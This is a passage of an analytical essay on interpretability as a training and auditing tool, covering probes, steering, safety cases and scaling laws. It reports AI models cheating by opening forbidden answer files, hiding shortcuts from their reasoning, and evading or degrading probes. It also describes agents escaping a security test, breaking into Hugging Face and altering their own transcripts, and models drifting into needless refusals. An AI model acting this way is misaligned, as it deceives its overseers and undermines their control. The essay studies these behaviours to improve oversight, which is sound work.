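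*Learning from Negative Examples* (2025), a small study of training texts that warn against something and end up teaching it, tested a version of this with sparse autoencoder features. When the researcher switched off the relevant features in the finished model, it still showed the unwanted behaviour 88% of the time. When the researcher instead switched them off during fine-tuning, the rate fell to 0%, with a modest loss on a coding test. This suggests that the timing of an intervention can matter as much as its target. But someone who already knew that the warnings caused the problem could also have removed them from the data.

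The main drawback of CAFT is that a model may need the deleted concept for other tasks. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a method meant to remove only the link between the concept and the task, leaving the concept available. The method also finds the direction from the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights, so nobody has to label the concept first.

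Preventative steering does the opposite of CAFT. It uses a persona vector, which is a steering vector for a character trait such as sycophancy (the habit of telling people what they want to hear). Researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait throughout fine-tuning, using the steering formula x′ = x + αv, and stop when training ends.

This works because the weights no longer have to learn the trait that the vector supplies. If the training data contain flattering answers and the vector already makes the model flattering, the model can predict those answers without its weights changing to make it more flattering, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. When developers remove the vector, they remove the flattery with it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) compared several such methods in nine experiments and found that a strength of α = 5 worked better than α = 1.

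Chen and Arditi developed the method in 2025 and tested it on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They preferred it to steering a model after training because it preserved more of the model's general abilities. But *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) points out that Chen and Arditi didn't check whether the model still refused dangerous requests. This omission is important because a vector that makes a model agreeable might easily affect how often it refuses.

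Inoculation prompting is a black-box version of the same idea. During training, developers add a prompt that asks for flattery, so that the model learns to connect the flattery with the prompt. They remove the prompt after training. The technique needs no access to activations and takes almost no extra work, so it is a good baseline for both methods.

### Fewer hallucinations

Goodfire's best-known demonstration concerns hallucinations, the false claims that models present as facts. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model, with reinforcement learning, which requires a score for each attempt. Checking every factual claim in a long answer takes a lot of resources, so they wanted a probe to supply the score.

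They began with a set of about 20,000 questions on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model with web search, checked the claims in Gemma's answers. The researchers then trained probes on Gemma's activations to reproduce Gemini's verdicts. When these probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide whether to keep it, retract it or correct it. Two more probes scored the retractions and corrections, and the reward was

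reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

where the original Gemma judged legibility and relevance by reading the text.

The probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the new model's text, so training could raise the score only by changing that text. The researchers hoped that learning to correct mistakes would be easier for the model than learning to fool the probes.

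The full system, which adds monitoring and correction to a retrained Gemma, reduced hallucinations by 58%. Probes monitor each answer as Gemma writes it, Gemma produces 32 possible responses to each flagged claim, and the system inserts the best one. Of the 58 points, 10 came from the retrained model making fewer false claims on its own, 13 from resolving flagged claims, and 35 from the effect of the inserted corrections on the rest of the answer, which apparently became more careful. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the original Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so more than half of the full reduction was available without changing what the model had learned.

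The training reduced the model's capabilities only slightly. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most about one point. It made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it didn't simply say less. In 1,000 comparisons judged by Gemini, its answers beat the original model's 50.9% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

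Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the judge for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, whereas the probes cost about $3,800. The savings are a strong argument for using probes as judges, but they don't show that probes produce a better model than Gemini's scores would. Choosing among 256 attempts with the probes beat choosing with Gemma's written grades by nearly 15 percentage points. Gemma's activations therefore contained useful information about its mistakes that was missing from its written grades.

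The researchers also used Gemini to measure the final result, which is a weakness. If Gemini consistently misjudges some type of claim, the probes have learned the same error and the evaluation won't reveal it. The team checked many labels by hand, which reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### Larger models and a habit that nobody could find in the data

Two more Goodfire studies in 2026 tested these ideas on other behaviours and on larger models. Both used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a post-training method that trains a model on pairs of answers to make the chosen answer in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one.

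In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) first used interpretability to inspect the data. They compared the sparse autoencoder features active in the chosen and rejected answers of Dolci, a public dataset, to predict which groups of features DPO would strengthen. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the changes they later measured. They also found examples in Dolci of compliance with unsafe requests, and models trained on it became less likely to refuse such requests.

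They then tried to prevent this in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping subtracts a concept score, s, from the ordinary reward:

r′ = r − λs

This was the only method that fairly consistently made models refuse harmful requests more often without also refusing harmless ones more often, and it kept much of the accuracy gained from DPO. Filtering could only stop a model from learning from the deleted examples, whereas raising λ could strengthen the safeguards beyond anything in the data. Inoculation prompting gave such inconsistent results that the researchers dropped it from this comparison.

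Other attempts by Bhalla and colleagues were less successful. When they tried to reduce one kind of formatting, such as bold text, they often reduced emoji and tables too. They also targeted four more specific habits in an 8-billion-parameter model, including flattering users who asked about physics, but clearly reduced only one, a tendency to invent web links on sensitive subjects. General sycophancy barely changed. They blame the lack of a clear signal in the data and the overlap between concepts.

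Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had more success with sycophancy in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*. OLMo 3, an open language model, becomes more sycophantic during DPO. It gives in more often when a user says that its answer to a factual question is wrong. Yet a language model that read the training pairs flagged fewer than 1% of them as sycophantic, and flagged more of the rejected answers than the chosen ones, so a developer would have found little to delete. Removing the 30,000 pairs that most activated a sycophancy probe reduced sycophancy only slightly.

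Data filtering, reward shaping and inoculation prompting all gave roughly the same trade-off as lowering the learning rate, which makes a model learn less of everything. The method that worked best was a penalty on the model's reliance on sycophancy:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × average of [(x · v)(g · v)]²

Here v is the sycophancy direction, x is the activation, and g is the gradient of the model's preference for the chosen answer. The part in square brackets is very similar to Goodfire's attribution for the pirate features. A model can still represent sycophancy under this penalty, but its loss increases if sycophancy influences which answer it prefers.

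With the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model's sycophancy stayed close to its pre-DPO level, and the model still gained nearly all of DPO's benchmark improvement. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering with the same direction gave moderate results.

This is the best evidence so far that interpretability can improve training, because nobody had planted the unwanted habit and several ordinary remedies failed. But the researchers already knew they were looking for sycophancy, and they didn't test adding new examples in which the model politely stands by a correct answer. All of this work also comes from Goodfire, and frontier models may be far larger than 32 billion parameters.

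Fel and colleagues also tested cheating in a number game, using Qwen3.5-9B. The model had to combine numbers to reach a target, and was told not to open a file containing it. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the rate of opening the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward almost eliminated the cheating and raised the rate of honest solutions to between 96% and 98%. Discarding attempts that opened the file worked in only one of three runs.

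The improvement carried over to chess puzzles that the model hadn't trained on. The original model opened a forbidden solution file in 30% of these puzzles, the model given ordinary training did so in 99%, and the models trained with a probe score did so in at most 0.4%. But opening a file is easy to detect, so a developer could simply subtract points for it, a baseline the researchers didn't include. Probes would be more useful for kinds of cheating that no simple rule can recognise.

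### When the measure becomes the target

The main objection to all these methods is Goodhart's law, since a tool used as a training target may stop measuring what it used to measure. Before training, a low score from a good deception probe is evidence that the model isn't deceiving anyone. After training has pushed that score down, a low score could mean either that the deception has gone or that the probe no longer detects it.

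If the probe stops working, developers lose both the repair and a tool they might have used to check the finished model. Amodei wants interpretability to be an independent test of finished models, which it can't be if developers have already trained on the results.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when researchers trained a model against a fixed probe, the training loss could fall to zero while the model kept complying with harmful requests. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that penalties based on simple probes and on language-model judges also failed to prevent cheating.

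Google described a related accident in October 2026, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. During one training run, the company accidentally applied its penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone judging the model only by its reasoning would have greatly overestimated its improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

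The accident is only an analogy for internal tools. Google's penalty acted on text, and a model can leave something out of its text without changing what it does. Activations are part of the computation that produces the behaviour, so it may be harder to change what a probe reads without changing the behaviour. But a probe reads only a small part of what an activation contains, so it may not be much harder. Google's numbers don't show what would happen to a probe, but they do show that the general worry applies to a leading company's training, not just laboratory examples.

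### Goodfire's replies

Goodfire accepts that naive training against a probe fails, but argues that the details decide the outcome. Its first reply is to work with gradient descent. Developers can use a probe to adjust the model's activations directly, or they can use the probe's score only as a reward for the text the model produces. Fel and colleagues compared these approaches on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model that often complied with harmful requests:

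| Training method | Harmfulness (0 to 1) | Safe prompts answered | Accuracy of the original probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 91% | 0.87 |
| DPO, using a judge that reads text | 0.25 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Direct training through a regularly updated probe | 0.16 | 91% | 0.64 |
| Reward from a frozen copy's activations | 0.01 | 67% | 0.84 |

The safe prompts are harmless requests that look dangerous, and the researchers didn't use these prompts to choose between versions of the model. Direct training badly damaged the original probe, while the reward from a frozen copy hardly affected it. Similarly, in the number game, direct training reduced the original probe's accuracy from 98% to 57%, close to guessing, but accuracy stayed between 87% and 90% when the researchers used the score only as a reward.

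These results support Goodfire's reply, but using the frozen copy had a serious drawback. The model with the lowest harmfulness score failed to answer a third of the safe prompts. With much longer training, models trained this way began to write repeated refusals or long moralising passages, which also score low on harmfulness. The probe still worked, but the models' behaviour had become useless, so developers have to check both the probe and the behaviour. The harmfulness experiments also used only one run per setting.

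Even after direct training, a newly trained probe could usually detect the behaviour again. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found the same for harmfulness and dishonesty when researchers kept updating the probes. This is encouraging for behaviours that people can label. But a new probe needs new labelled examples, which nobody could supply for a hidden goal they didn't know about.

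In the hallucination experiment, the reward probes worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the frozen copy's. Goodfire says the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that more training could change this.

Goodfire's second reply is to use different tools for training and testing. Training tools have to use little compute because they run on every example. Developers might use sparse autoencoders for training and save slower methods, such as activation oracles and AI agents that investigate a model, for one thorough check before release.

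This makes sense only if the tools make different mistakes. Suppose a model would give 1,000 deceptive answers, and a training tool detects 900 of them. If training eliminates those 900, the remaining 100 are the ones the first tool misses. A second tool may detect 90% of deceptive answers in general but only 20% of these, perhaps because both tools rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts. It would then find 20 and miss 80. Goodfire recognises this limit and hopes that more flexible tools will share fewer assumptions.

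The company's leaders agreed on *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that the techniques are immature and probably shouldn't be used on frontier models yet. This is a more cautious position than some of their critics suggest they hold.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

An experiment could settle much of the disagreement. Researchers would need a behaviour they can count without interpretability tools, such as opening a forbidden file or giving in to a user who is wrong. They would train one group of models with an interpretability tool and another with the best ordinary data and rewards, at equal cost. A third group, the control, would get the same amount of training with no attempt to change the behaviour.

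A separate team would then examine the models with different tools, without knowing which group each came from. That team should choose its tools and alarm thresholds before training starts, and test them on matched examples of good and bad behaviour. For each tool, the researchers would calculate

lost detection = accuracy on control models − accuracy on models trained with interpretability

Researchers should also plant a second, unrelated problem in every model and keep it secret from the training team. This would show whether training on a sycophancy tool, for example, makes a hidden goal harder to find. They should repeat the experiment with longer training and larger models, since a method that is safe for 300 steps at 12 billion parameters may not be safe for a frontier model.

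If the tool's score improves much more than the counted behaviour does, or if lost detection grows with more training, the objection is right and developers should keep these tools out of training. Goodfire would have a good case if the behaviour improves more than with ordinary methods, lost detection stays near zero, and the second team still finds the planted problem. Fel and colleagues have already done parts of this by counting the cheating directly and testing old and new probes afterwards. But they tested mostly with other probes, and on models of at most 32 billion parameters, so the most important addition is a second team with different tools.

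## Could interpretability show that a model is safe?

Suppose a developer is about to release a model so capable that a single serious flaw could cause a catastrophe. The model has passed every test, but a model that hides its goals might pass them too. The strongest claim for interpretability is that examining its internals could still justify trusting the model.

Showing that a model is safe is much harder than finding a problem, which investigators can confirm by other means. If they find nothing, either the model has no hidden goal or the tool missed one. To judge which is more likely, they need to know how often the tool misses hidden goals.

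### What a clean result is worth

In an invented example, the developers think there is a 10% chance that their model has a serious hidden problem. They scan it with a tool that catches a fraction c of such problems and raises a false alarm on 5% of models that have none. After a clean result, the chance of a problem is

P(problem | clean) = 0.10 × (1 − c) / [0.10 × (1 − c) + 0.90 × 0.95]

| Problems the tool catches | Chance of a problem after a clean result | Chance of a problem after an alarm |
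|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 53% |
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 99% | 0.12% | 69% |

An alarm from even the worst of these tools would justify a serious investigation. But a clean result from that tool reduces the risk by slightly less than half. Developers who want the risk below one in 1,000 need a tool that catches more than 99% of serious hidden problems.

Nobody knows any tool's catch rate on real frontier models, because nobody has a set of frontier models with confirmed hidden problems to test it on. The set would also have to be large. If a tool catches all of n cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, so showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 cases without a miss. *AuditBench* has only 56 models, all with planted behaviours.

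Even a large collection of real cases would probably make the tools look better than they are. It would include only cases that somebody had detected, so it would leave out every problem that all existing methods miss.

Some problems are also harder to detect than others. Suppose that half of the 10% risk comes from simple flaws, of which the tool catches 95%, and half from models that conceal their goals, of which it catches 20%. A clean result then lowers the total risk to 4.7%, and 94% of what remains comes from models that conceal their goals. The scan mostly reduces the risk from simple flaws, which worried the developers less.

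### Nanda's argument against high reliability

Many people who favour interpretability argue that a deceptive model could fake its answers much more easily than its thoughts. Neel Nanda used to believe that this made interpretability a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. In May 2025 he rejected that view, writing that people who make the argument are right about the flaws of black-box methods but don't hold interpretability to the same standard.

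Nanda expects that neither approach, on its current path, will give highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor a superintelligent system (one far more capable than people). He suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe as a rough standard for high reliability.

Some of Nanda's reasons are the known errors and omissions of current tools, but others would apply to better tools too. Models seem to contain many rare special cases and half-learned habits alongside their cleaner mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception belongs among the cleaner mechanisms but isn't sure, so he can't say whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough or whether it would take 99.99%. Researchers also have no independent record of what a model is doing to check their explanations against. And a sufficiently capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools give misleading results.

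This is partly a forecast about future research, and Nanda says he isn't very confident in it. He makes exceptions for a major change in how companies train models or how researchers study them, and for huge numbers of AI systems working on the problem. The second is less far-fetched now than it was in 2025, although Claude Code and Claude Fable 5 achieved little when researchers had them try to get more out of today's tools.

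One proposal is to run only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of the model, they could leave out the rest, along with any hidden goal it contained, without having to prove that the rest was harmless. Nanda thinks this might work under a strict enough definition of understanding, but he worries that the exact numerical values of features can carry information that doesn't appear in their labels. OpenAI's test of its autoencoder on GPT-4 suggests that doing this now would also make the model much less capable.

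Developers might settle for knowing whether deception is rising or falling from one generation of models to the next. If each fairly honest model helps make its successor more honest, developers would not need to find every deceptive mechanism. A tool that missed half the deception in every model could still show the trend. But if newer models are better at hiding deception, the tool's count could fall while deception rises.

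Nanda still wants interpretability to be one layer among several, including black-box checks that are harder to fool than a simple question. For example, testers can question many copies of a model separately and look for inconsistencies, or edit its written reasoning to include the conclusion that it isn't being tested. Nanda says a method adds value if it has "some signal and is de-correlated", even if it misses many things. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes this passage approvingly.

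### Checks that fail together

"De-correlated" is the important word here. Suppose a behavioural test misses 20% of serious problems and an internal scan misses 25%. If their misses are independent, both miss a problem 0.20 × 0.25 = 5% of the time. If the scan misses everything that the test misses, both miss it 20% of the time, and the scan adds nothing. In general,

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

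where m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. A correlation of 0.3 gives about 10%, twice the figure for independent checks. If both checks come back clean on the model from the earlier example, and each has an independent 5% false alarm rate, the 10% risk falls to 0.6% with independent misses but only to 2.4% with complete overlap.

Internal and external checks may miss different problems. Developers usually put much more training pressure on what a model says and does than on its activations, so the activations might show something the model has learned to leave out of its text. A model may also tamper with the text investigators read.

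OpenAI's agents appear to have tried to tamper with transcripts of their own behaviour in July 2026, when they escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, investigated with Redwood Research, relying mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked into how to "spoof, edit, or delete" those transcripts, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the ones it evaluated. A probe reading the agents' activations wouldn't have depended on the altered text.

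But there is no sign that anyone used one. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. METR couldn't even query the main model involved. The incident is a good reason to have a check that doesn't rely on transcripts, but it provides no evidence that current interpretability tools could provide one.

Layers of safeguards also help only if they are running. OpenAI believes that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that system wasn't in use at the time. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's safety disclosures, reports that Anthropic failed to notice a gap in its chemical and biological misuse classifiers for eleven months. Anyone who multiplied the miss rates of these safeguards would have badly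 overestimated the protection they gave.

There is little direct evidence about how often internal and external checks miss the same problems. Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 revealed misbehaviour that ordinary tests had missed, and Henry notes that steering in random directions didn't. However, researchers still needed a behavioural test to see its effect, so this was one improved check rather than two independent ones. Different tools in *AuditBench* were good at finding different behaviours, which is mildly encouraging.

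Researchers could run an internal and an external check on the same models and count how many problems both miss. With miss rates of 20% and 25% on 56 models, the expected number of shared misses would be about 3 if the checks were independent and about 11 if their misses overlapped as much as possible. A sample of this size is large enough to tell those two extremes apart, at least for planted problems, but too small to detect a small correlation.

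The choice of prompts could cause behavioural tests and interpretability tools to miss many of the same problems. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a rare trigger, and no tester includes that trigger, its activations may look as normal as its behaviour. Running more tools on the same prompts wouldn't help much. Using the same language model to judge both transcripts and NLA text could also create shared misses, because the judge might dismiss the same warning sign in both.

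A model trying to avoid detection makes the problem worse because it could wait for a situation in which it expects to get past every check. Checks that fail independently in ordinary use might then fail together when they are most needed. Probes can also be evaded. Henry cites an experiment by Bailey and colleagues that reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, although this required access to the probe or control over the model's training.

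### METR's reviews of Anthropic's argument

A safety case is a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Its author can combine several imperfect pieces of evidence but has to explain how they support the conclusion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has much of this structure. Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known problems.

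The most relevant claim is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour in general, and that Anthropic doesn't know about, is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four reasons. Two, its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones, support a rating of "unlikely". The other two, how it trained these models and what it has learned from training processes designed to be adversarial, support only "somewhat unlikely".

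Four moderately strong reasons can add up to a very strong case, but only if they are at least partly independent. Anthropic's experience with earlier models presumably comes partly from the same kinds of tests it uses on current ones. If those tests have missed the same flaw in every generation, two of the four reasons fail together.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk arguments. It agreed with the conclusions but doubted some of the evidence. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was low, partly because of the model's limited capabilities, but warned that the evaluations might miss misaligned reasoning.

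In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. It recommended investigating evaluation awareness and hidden misaligned reasoning more deeply.

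METR also said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence that the model doesn't misbehave often and visibly, but much weaker evidence that it wouldn't misbehave only in a rare situation, or only once it was capable enough to succeed.

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk to "low" in its August report. In their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with this rating as their best guess, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing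 from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although Jurkovic and colleagues write that it made no redactions and that they didn't change their conclusions.

It makes sense to put more weight on limited capabilities. If a model can't cause a catastrophe, its developer doesn't need to know its goals to rule out that danger. Testers can also measure many capabilities by giving the model difficult tasks, as long as it isn't deliberately underperforming. But this argument gets weaker as models improve, and Anthropic lists among its report's limitations that capabilities could change suddenly with scale. Once a developer can no longer argue that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe,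 it needs much better evidence about the model's goals or much stronger safeguards.

### What a safety case would need from interpretability

Interpretability could support several parts of an argument like Anthropic's, but each would need different evidence:

| Claim in the safety case | What interpretability could contribute | What developers would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no strong covert capabilities | A measure of how much it can work out without writing anything down | The measure detects such reasoning in models known to do it |
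| It has no severe misalignment in general | A search for hidden goals that doesn't rely on its answers | The search catches nearly all such goals in realistic cases |
| It has no dangerous behaviour that appears only in rare situations | A search of its weights for behaviour that no test has triggered | The search works without knowing the trigger |
| Safeguards would stop it from causing a catastrophe | A probe that monitors its activations during use | The probe still works when the model knows about it and tries to evade it |

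The searches for hidden goals and rare behaviours are the most ambitious. Developers would need to know what share of these problems the searches catch, and they shouldn't measure this themselves on problems they planted. A separate team could use several training methods to hide many different goals in models similar to the one awaiting release, then give the investigators a mixture of these and models with no planted goals. Developers would then have to argue that natural problems are no harder to find than planted ones. This is the weakest step because nobody knows whether it is true.

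A catch rate measured in one setting may also not hold in another. Henry mentions a 2021 study of BERT, an early language model, in which a neuron that seemed to represent a single simple concept on one dataset didn't follow the same pattern on another. A safety case should therefore specify which prompts, tasks and models researchers tested a tool on. If the developers retrain the model, or have used the tool to shape its training, they need to measure the catch rate again.

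Interpretability could more easily help by answering an objection to other evidence, such as that a model behaved well only because it recognised the tests. Developers can try to suppress that recognition, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5. If they can show that the suppression worked and the model still behaves well, the objection becomes much weaker. This would strengthen the behavioural evidence, but it would not prove that the model has no hidden goals.

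A scan that finds no problems can also do harm. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using mechanistic interpretability for safety. A scan that catches half of all hidden problems is useful as an extra check, but if a company drops a test that would have caught 80% of them because the scan came back clean, its model becomes less safe.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that companies are ready for formal safety cases. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI might undermine human control, and that companies' claims about this are too vague to verify or disprove. It is also hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has taught them to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce more evidence,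 by forming hypotheses about the risks and finding creative ways to test them, and publish as much of it as they can.

If a company says only "We scanned the model and found no deception," outsiders have almost nothing to check. The company could instead report that its tool found 41 of 50 goals that another team had hidden, describe the nine it missed, and list the prompts it used to scan the new model. Outsiders could then estimate how much a clean result should reassure them, and they could object if the nine missed goals were the dangerous ones.

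## Understanding compared with scaling

Developers can improve a model without understanding how it works. Companies have made language models better largely by using more parameters, data and computing power, and much of their safety training also works without anyone examining the model's internals. So the case for interpretability depends partly on what the same money and researchers would achieve with these other methods.

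### What a scaling law predicts

Developers can estimate some of the results of scaling before they pay for it. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 language models and fitted a formula to their loss, or average prediction error:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the error that even an ideal predictor would make, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the extra error from a finite model and finite data. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

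The team's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training data. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 ≈ 1.937

With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data, it gives

L = 1.69 + 0.0382 + 0.0856 ≈ 1.814

Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the larger model needs 100 times as much to lower the loss by about 6%. The probability it assigns to the correct next token rises from about 14% to 16% (as a geometric mean), and the loss above the floor of 1.69 halves. Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. On one collection of web text, Chinchilla's prediction error was 3.5% lower than that of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but Chinchilla scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge.

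These values are now mostly of historical interest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed much of the data from the colours of the dots in a published chart and found that the formula fitted it badly. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to inflate the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset. The corrected formula is

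L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it predicts a fall from 1.974 to 1.886 in the same example, about 30% less than the original. Hoffmann and colleagues' practical advice, to increase parameters and data in equal proportion, survived the correction, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found it robust. Forecasts of the loss itself are less dependable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap grew between the small models used to fit it and the large ones it was meant to predict.

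We would learn almost nothing about a model's goals or habits from even a perfect forecast of its loss. Suppose that one training token in a million depends on whether the speaker flatters people. A model that gives the flattering word a probability of 90% and one that gives it 10% would differ in average loss by about 2.2 millionths. The tenfold rise in parameters and data changes the loss by more than 50,000 times as much. Two models could therefore have the same loss to four decimal places and treat their users quite differently. The scaling law also covers only pretraining, and developers shape much of a model's character afterwards.

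Goodfire similarly complains that scaling curves describe the results of training only at the coarsest level. This is a good reason to use other methods to find out what a model has learned, but those include ordinary behavioural tests as well as interpretability.

### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for relying on scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had spent years trying to use human understanding of the game. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human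 vocal tract.

Sutton argues that researchers plan as though the available computing power were fixed. Building human knowledge into their systems helps at first, and is satisfying, but the gains level off. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and someone using search or learning on a much larger scale overtakes them.

This could be a problem for intentional design. People who choose which features a model should learn from may be repeating the chess researchers' mistake, and a larger model trained without that guidance may do better. Sutton also calls the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and advises researchers to stop looking for simple ways to think about them. That is close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection to mechanistic interpretability, and it would count against interpreting models as well as shaping them.

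Goodfire replies that it does not want to write neural networks by hand or build in human rules of thumb. The AI models that decide what to keep from each example would add computation to backpropagation, one of the field's most general methods. Goodfire expects this to help developers get much more out of scaling.

The reply works fairly well for safety. In Sutton's examples, people tell a program how to play chess or recognise speech, but someone who removes flattery from training is choosing what the model should do, and more computing power can't make that choice for them. Developers already make such choices when they pick rewards and data. The reply is weaker for tools that are built on a theory of how models work. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are built on the assumption that activations are sums of a few directions, and Goodfire acknowledges that neural networks also have curved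 structures that it doesn't yet know how to characterise or use without a lot of effort. Methods that use more computing power could easily make such a theory obsolete, as they did with hand-built chess knowledge.

Researchers could test which side is right by measuring how an interpretability method's advantage changes with scale. If it beats the best ordinary training by 10 points in a 7-billion-parameter model, by 5 at 70 billion and by 1 at 700 billion, Sutton's pattern is repeating. The sycophancy penalty that Fel and colleagues tested worked at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, which is mildly encouraging. But that range is less than fivefold, and Sutton's lesson concerns much larger increases in computation.

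### Has understanding made models more capable?

The usual example of a better architecture inspired by interpretability is the one Potts gives, in which the discovery of induction heads helped researchers design another kind of language model. It is hard to say how much this was worth. A useful way to measure such a gain is to ask how much extra computing power would have produced the same improvement. On the rough curve used earlier, where the error above the floor falls as compute^(−0.15), a design that reduces this error by 5% is worth

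(1/0.95)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.4

times as much compute. A company about to spend a billion dollars on training would happily pay for that. An insight from interpretability could therefore be very valuable while looking tiny on a chart of loss, but someone would need to make the measurement, and also show that the designers wouldn't have found the improvement by trial and error.

Chinchilla is a well-measured case of an insight replacing computing power. Earlier research had suggested that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying both by about 3.2. Chinchilla, the model they trained this way, outperformed Gopher with a quarter of its parameters and the same training compute. They learned this about how language models train by comparing the losses of finished models, without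 looking inside them. Supporters of scaling and supporters of understanding could both cite the result, but it isn't evidence for interpretability.

Some of the most striking discoveries from inside models have taught people something without improving the models. Researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, and taught them to four grandmasters, who then solved more of the test positions. The sample was small, and the result would be more convincing with a comparison group of grandmasters who practised without the concepts. One of the researchers later wrote Goodfire's essay on intentional design. The work did not make AlphaZero stronger. The program had learned the concepts through search and playing against itself, the methods that Sutton recommends, so interpretability extracted knowledge that computation had already produced.

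Goodfire's work with scientific models, such as Evo 2, is similar. The company also reports using interpretability to identify a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease. If models of proteins, genomes and materials contain much more that scientists don't know, as Goodfire believes, extracting it may be the most valuable use of interpretability.

The hallucination experiment by Prasad and colleagues is the most direct evidence for the capability claim. Their probes cost about one ninetieth as much as the search-equipped judge they replaced, so a developer can grade and train on far more answers. But the trained model became more reliable without becoming more capable in general.

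Progress by ordinary means was enormous over the same period. METR measures it with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that it can complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which works out at

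2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

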